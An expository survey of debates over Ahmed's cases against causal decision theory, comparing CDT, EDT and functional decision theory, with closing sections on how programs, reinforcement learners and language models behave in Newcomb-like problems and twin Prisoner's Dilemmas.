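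This answers the charge that CDT recommends a bad act only by having it recommend none, and she still has to do something. Schwarz allows that some unstable states are better than others, measured by how well the agent expects to do in them. Being sure of tossing the coin scores highest, at 5 − d, while being sure of either city scores 0. But once she is sure that she will perform an act, how well she expects to do is just the news value of that act. On this measure, CDT therefore ranks her options as EDT does whenever there is no equilibrium. It would also recommend giving up her arms, provided that an even chance of life without them is better than death.

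A causalist can accept all this and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is an equilibrium. So a causalist can accept Ahmed's verdict about the coin without accepting EDT.

Schwarz relies on a similar ranking elsewhere. In Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, an agent chooses whether to press a button and can then bet that a predictor foresaw her choice. If she takes the bet, pressing loses her $0.50 for certain. Not pressing gains her $0.50 if the predictor foresaw it and loses her $1.50 otherwise. CDT favours pressing if she is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected her to press. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that she should settle into the best equilibrium, where she does not press. But if her confidence starts at 70% and she follows Skyrms's adjustments, she will move towards pressing and a certain loss. She avoids that loss only because Schwarz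 adds the rule about the best equilibrium, which again ranks states by how well she expects to do in them.

### Could there be such a Death?

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, objects that Ahmed needs to explain how Death can foresee choices but not coin tosses. Death might fit statistical models to the agent's past behaviour, but she has never met him before, and meeting him is just the kind of event that would break her habits. He might instead simulate her reasoning, but then he will reach the same even split between the cities that she does. Since her final choice seems random even to her, Lu argues that a perfect simulation of her deliberation can't tell him where she will go.

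The argument about simulation overlooks that something can seem random to the agent without being random. Soares and Levinstein imagine her deciding with a mental coin that she can't predict but Death can. If some deterministic process in her brain breaks the tie, then a Death who copies her whole brain, rather than just her reasoning, will know how it breaks. He still could not predict a coin that lands by pure chance. Ahmed needs Death to have this combination of powers, though it is far-fetched.

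Lu also doubts the intuition in favour of the coin, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches her movements and expression until she kicks. She should use the gadget, as CDT recommends, because it stops him from anticipating her shot. In the second, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget now gives her a scar and no benefit, and that people who favour Ahmed's coin are imagining the goalkeeper with his eyes open.

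Some of them may be. But the second case closely resembles Dicing with Death, and the gadget isn't obviously useless there. If the goalkeeper foresees nearly every deliberate choice but can't foresee the gadget, kickers who choose a side score about 1% of the time, and those who use the gadget score about half the time, so a spectator who had bet on the kicker would want her to use it.

Lu grants that causalists will do badly if the case is possible and they can't randomise for free, but says that Death has given them bad options. Causalists say much the same about Newcomb's problem, but the reply is less convincing here because evidentialists survive more often even though everyone who meets Death faces one safe city, one deadly city and a coin at the same price.

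Survival rates don't settle the matter, though. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a game in which followers of EDT earn less than followers of one version of CDT. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. She gets 400 if she says "Up" on heads and the demon guesses wrong, and far less otherwise. Any sensible player says "Up" on heads. On tails, EDT favours "Down", which is worth 44, but a player who does this lets the demon infer heads whenever she says "Up", so she averages only 42. A player who follows Gallow's causal theory always says "Up", so the demon can't infer how the coin landed, and she averages 127.

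Ahmed needs people to agree that refusing the coin is foolish in this particular case, because judging decision theories by whose followers do best would sometimes count against EDT.

### A seller who is right three times out of four

A causalist may be unmoved by a case that involves Death and his appointment book. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) replaces Death with a seller who predicts the buyer's choice with only 75% accuracy. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. He has no way of randomising his choice that is unpredictable to her.

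Whichever box he buys, it has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. He can therefore expect to get back $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25, so under EDT he should buy nothing. CDT instead evaluates the boxes using his credences about yesterday's prediction. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain money. Under CDT that box is worth at least $1.50, a profit of at least $0.50, so he should buy a box.

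The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors bot that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

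They also turn the offer into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event and expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have avoided any loss by refusing to pay on Monday and refusing to buy on Tuesday.

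In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz answers that this uses the credences the buyer had before deliberating. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, a choice is rational only if it is best by the credences the buyer has when he makes it. If he is about to buy box 1, he should think that it is probably empty and that box 2 is probably full, so buying box 1 isn't rational, and the same reasoning rules out buying box 2. If he is about to walk away, he should think both boxes are probably full, so walking away isn't rational either. He should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will resolve, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an evidentialist, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

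If she can foresee it, there is no equilibrium, as with Death. Schwarz then finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, but says he could understand someone who held that no option is permissible and none is forbidden. On that view, paying $0.20 on Monday might be a sensible precaution for someone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday.

This is a good reply for a buyer whose hesitation really is unpredictable. It doesn't help a buyer who is a deterministic program if the seller has its source code. Access to a coin doesn't fully protect the buyer either. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that ordinary CDT never requires him to toss one, and that a seller who can see him tossing could empty both boxes when he does. CDT would then advise against tossing.

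Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* criticizes CDT for treating present and future choices differently. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. The agent can take either box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A 99% reliable brain scan has already predicted which box she will take, and the money is in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 affects neither her eventual choice nor the contents of the boxes. CDT treats her later choice as something to forecast, so it values waiting at $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000. But it values taking at least one of the boxes now at $500,000 or more, so it recommends turning down the free $1,000.

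Joyce's defence of refusing the coin doesn't help here. On his account, the gambles available in five minutes are as good as the ones available now, and the agent would also have $1,000.

### A causal theory that buys the coin

Unlike Betting on the Past, Dicing with Death doesn't depend on dominance, since neither city does better than the coin in every state. A theory could therefore respect dominance, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still pay for the coin. Soares and Levinstein think it is clear that the agent should buy the coin, but they don't rule out that some version of CDT might recommend buying it.

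Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a promising candidate. The buyer has a range of credences about each box rather than a single one, and he judges each option by its expected value at the least favourable point in the range. He then buys neither box, because each might well be empty. The same rule works against Death. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, each city is worth 0 at worst, while the coin is worth 5 − d whatever q is. The agent therefore pays for the coin, and her reason is causal, because the toss protects her wherever Death already is.

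Zollman identifies a problem with this rule. Suppose she tosses the coin and it comes up Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is still worth 0 at worst, so learning the result has made her situation look worse, and she would rather not have looked. She would also rather toss the coin again, and she could go on paying for tosses forever unless something commits her to the first result.

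## Functional decision theory and AI agents in Ahmed's cases

No human being will meet Ahmed's Death, but a computer program could face a similar predictor. People rarely encounter exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems are different, because other agents can copy or inspect their source code or their weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. Such copies are central to how an agent reasons under functional decision theory (FDT).

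### Copies, seeds and coins

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a predictor that knows the input in advance can forecast the program's choice by running a copy first.

Many programs also use randomness. A language model, for example, usually computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one. The draw typically comes from a deterministic routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A predictor with the model's weights and the seed can reproduce every draw, while one with only the weights can work out the probabilities. Even the first predictor can't foresee a draw that uses a number from a physical source, such as electronic noise. So Lu's puzzle about how Death could foresee choices but not coin tosses has an easy answer here. Death has a copy of the program and its seed, but these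 don't let him predict a physical coin toss.

A program can also face a version of Betting on the Past without having any view about whether the universe is deterministic. Suppose someone saved a copy of it yesterday, and let P be the proposition that the saved copy, given today's input, takes Bet 2. Billy can settle the bet by running the saved copy, whereas with Suzie he seemed to have no way of finding out who had won except by watching her hand. A program that follows CDT still takes Bet 1, because nothing it does today affects the saved copy, and it loses $1 unless a hardware fault makes the two runs differ. Such a fault corresponds to Lewis's small miracle. But this version is very close to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many causalists are content to take both boxes.

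Access to its own code can also cause problems for the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that an agent who knew its own source code and every logical truth would already know what it was going to do. EDT's formula is then undefined for any other act, because it divides by the agent's credence in that act, which is zero. Real programs don't know every logical truth, but they may still have this problem.

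### Choosing the output of a procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should ask which output would lead to the best outcome. If two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on it. For example, if one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, a calculator on the other side of the world will almost certainly show 7336 for the same sum, although neither affects the other. Occasional errors weaken this dependence but don't remove it.

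The difference from CDT is easiest to see in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT, the agent defects, because that earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Under FDT, she cooperates, because her twin runs the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion.

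Soares and Levinstein write the two theories in matching formulas:

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Procedure = a)) × u(a, s)

Here do(X = x) means setting X to x in a diagram of what depends on what, updating everything downstream of X, and leaving the rest unchanged. CDT applies this operation to the agent's act, so an earlier forecast stays the same. FDT applies it to the output of her decision procedure, which changes both her act and any forecast that depends on that output.

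MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a rule rather than a single act and uses a logical notion of causation. If twins have identical source code, changing one twin's policy could mean changing what the code produces on one machine, which doesn't affect the other twin, or changing what it produces wherever it runs, which does. FDT uses the second, logical sense.

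### The coin at $1

Soares and Levinstein's version of Dicing with Death puts a value of $1,000 on survival. Both cities are free to choose, and the coin costs $1. Death perfectly foresees where the agent will go if she doesn't buy it. With q as her credence that Death is in Aleppo, the options are worth:

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 × (1 − q) | $0 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 × q | $0 |
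| Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

Under both CDT and FDT, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, because it gives her an even chance of survival wherever Death is. Under CDT, the better city is always worth at least $500, so she should not buy the coin. Under FDT, whichever city her procedure outputs, Death has forecast that city and she dies. She should therefore buy the coin at any price below $500, as under EDT.

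A causalist could look for a version of CDT that also recommends buying the coin, such as the worst-case rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. Soares and Levinstein therefore add a case where no such version will help. In Death on Olympus, the agent can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Olympus is therefore worth −$1 if she survives and $500 if she dies. Both cities are worth more than Olympus wherever Death is waiting, so any theory that follows dominance recommends a city, where a perfect predictor will find her. An agent who follows FDT climbs the mountain and gets $500. This case counts against more versions of CDT than Ahmed's coin does, but it is less persuasive, because a causalist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can defend going to a city in the same way.

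FDT's verdict on the coin also depends on how Death makes his forecasts. Soares and Levinstein say a reliable appointment book is enough, because its contents depend on the agent's procedure no matter how they came to be accurate. But they also imagine a version of Newcomb's problem where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor bases the prediction only on eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes, since her eye colour doesn't depend on her procedure. If Death based his forecasts on birthplace and was right just as often, she would presumably keep her dollar, as CDT recommends. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they need a more general theory of when a forecast depends on a procedure.

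### Does the ancient past depend on Suzie's procedure?

FDT's recommendation in Betting on the Past depends on the same question. If P depends on Suzie's procedure, the output "Bet 2" makes P true and wins her $1, while "Bet 1" makes P false and loses her $1, so she should take Bet 2. If P doesn't depend on her procedure, her credence in it is the same for both bets, so Bet 1 is better by $9, as under CDT.

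Suzie can make it true that the state of the world in 10 million BC leads to Bet 2, because P is about what that state leads to under the laws, including her choice. She does this without making the past any different from what it was, just as a program's choice is the output of its code but doesn't rewrite the code. On this reasoning, she takes Bet 2 whatever date Billy picks. Yesterday's world perhaps depends on her procedure in a way that the ancient world doesn't, since the procedure already existed yesterday and nothing in 10 million BC was computing anything like it. But P requires only that the earlier state lead to her taking Bet 2, and this can be true of either date.

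This treatment of determinism differs from Lewis's and Dorr's. On Lewis's account, the laws would have failed if Suzie had chosen differently, and on Dorr's, the past would have been different. Here the past and the laws both stay the same, but the mathematical fact about what those laws yield when applied to that past would have been different.

But Billy can reword the bet. Suppose he lists all the ancient states that lead to Bet 2 under a named system of laws, and lets P be the proposition that the world was in one of them. P is now purely about the ancient world. If that world doesn't vary with Suzie's procedure, neither does P, and FDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose. To recommend Bet 2, a functional decision theorist would have to say that the ancient state itself depends on a procedure that nothing was running at the time. The program with a saved copy avoids this problem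 because the copy runs the same procedure. EDT recommends Bet 2 under either wording, since the bet Suzie takes is equally good evidence about P in both.

### Why not just accept EDT?

EDT, Ahmed's own theory, also recommends buying the coin, arguably with less machinery than FDT. Soares and Levinstein reject EDT because of a case they call XOR Blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

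If she pays, there are no termites, and if she refuses, there are. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays. But paying does nothing about termites, and under CDT she refuses. She also refuses under FDT, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on her procedure, although whether she gets the letter does. With t as the probability of termites, Soares and Levinstein calculate:

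Pay: −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × t

In these calculations, refusing is better by $1,000 whatever the probability of termites, t. But they include the $1,000 payment even when there are termites, although someone who would pay never gets the letter in that case. Without that payment, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t). If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000.

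Buying Ahmed's coin makes people more likely to survive, whereas being willing to pay the blackmailer changes who gets letters but not how many houses have termites. An evidentialist can reply that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay nearly always have sound houses. She can add that, before any letter came, she would happily have committed herself to refusing. Even so, if she uses the coin case as an objection to causalists, she has to explain why paying for good news about termites isn't an equally serious problem for her own view.

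### Supposing the impossible

An agent who uses FDT to compare her options has to suppose that her procedure gives an output it doesn't actually give. When the function and input are fixed, this is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 instead of 7336. Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together.

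Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that draws on a referee report, explains why this is a serious gap. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's credences would probably also violate the laws of probability, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether she should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. Schwarz wonders why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible.

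The lack of a theory matters little in the coin case, because it is obvious which outputs are meant to vary together. It matters much more in the bet on the ancient past, where the theory would have to determine whether P varies at all.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin a man unless he pays $1, and the man knows that he will never face such a threat again. He pays if he follows CDT, but if he follows FDT he refuses, because blackmailers are less likely to threaten people who would refuse. Among people who face the threat, followers of CDT do much better, but followers of FDT face it less often. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

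In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have existed, so FDT recommends having them. People in his position who follow CDT lead happier lives.

An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime might still choose FDT, depending on the environment. FDT would be a bad choice if someone punished agents for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such punishment as unfair because it targets the way agents decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will choose. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others, and says a sense of pride would let it resist blackmail. Giving a CDT agent such motives is a sensible alternative to FDT for blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma,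 but it is hard to think of an ordinary desire that would make the agent buy Ahmed's coin.

### What learning systems settle on

Programmers don't usually give an AI system an explicit decision theory, so its choices in cases like Ahmed's depend largely on its training. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error when their rewards depend on predictions of their behaviour. Each program estimates the reward from each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. The predictor knows the program's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action, but not which action a given random draw will select.

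In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 or 0 and taking both pays 15 or 5, depending on the prediction. A program would average 10 by always taking one box and 5 by always taking both. But under any given policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more on average than taking one. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy, so it can only settle on taking both boxes.

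In Death in Damascus, where survival is worth 10 and death 0, the only policy a program can settle on is an even split between the cities. Its average of 5 is the highest possible. Some programs never settle on it because they nearly always take whichever action looks best at the moment, while others shift their probabilities more gradually. Bell and colleagues tested the gradual kind on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Over at least 20,000 runs at each setting, the program reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

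These programs can randomise without paying a fee, so they don't face Ahmed's choice. The result would probably be different if the predictor had the random seed and could foresee each draw. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem when the predictor forecasts the action itself and the program can't randomise unpredictably. In the coin case, each city would then always yield 0 and the coin would average 5 minus its fee. A program that tried every option should therefore learn to buy the coin, though it would learn this by dying repeatedly, which Ahmed's agent can't do.

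In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that judges each policy by its worst case when it has no basis for assigning probabilities. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Averaged over 1,000 simulated rounds, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the same threshold at which EDT switches. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. But they gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that one can program an agent to take one box, but it doesn't show what an agent would learn from experience.

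### What language models say and do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. Some ask what CDT or EDT would recommend, and others ask what the model itself would do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, credit this work with first showing that more capable models tend to favour EDT, and note that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. FDT agrees with EDT on most of these questions, so the trend may be a move away from CDT rather than towards Ahmed's view in particular. What models say in their answers may also differ from what they do when they have to choose.

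Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They took 10 samples per decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They began cooperating every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and in its written reasoning it tended to describe the other player's choice as beyond its control, much as a causalist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

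The six models appear to follow EDT or FDT, and they often wrote in their reasoning that similar players would choose alike. But some also cooperated when the score was no evidence of how the other player would choose. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified this score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when it reached 100%. Three models also cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. So at least some of this cooperation is probably a response to the word "similarity" rather than to evidence about the other player.

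None of these studies tested an AI system on Betting on the Past or offered one a coin toss for a price. Dicing with Death would be fairly easy to stage. An experimenter could run a copy of a model with the same prompt and seed, put the reward in whichever city the copy didn't choose, and offer to sell the model a physical coin toss.
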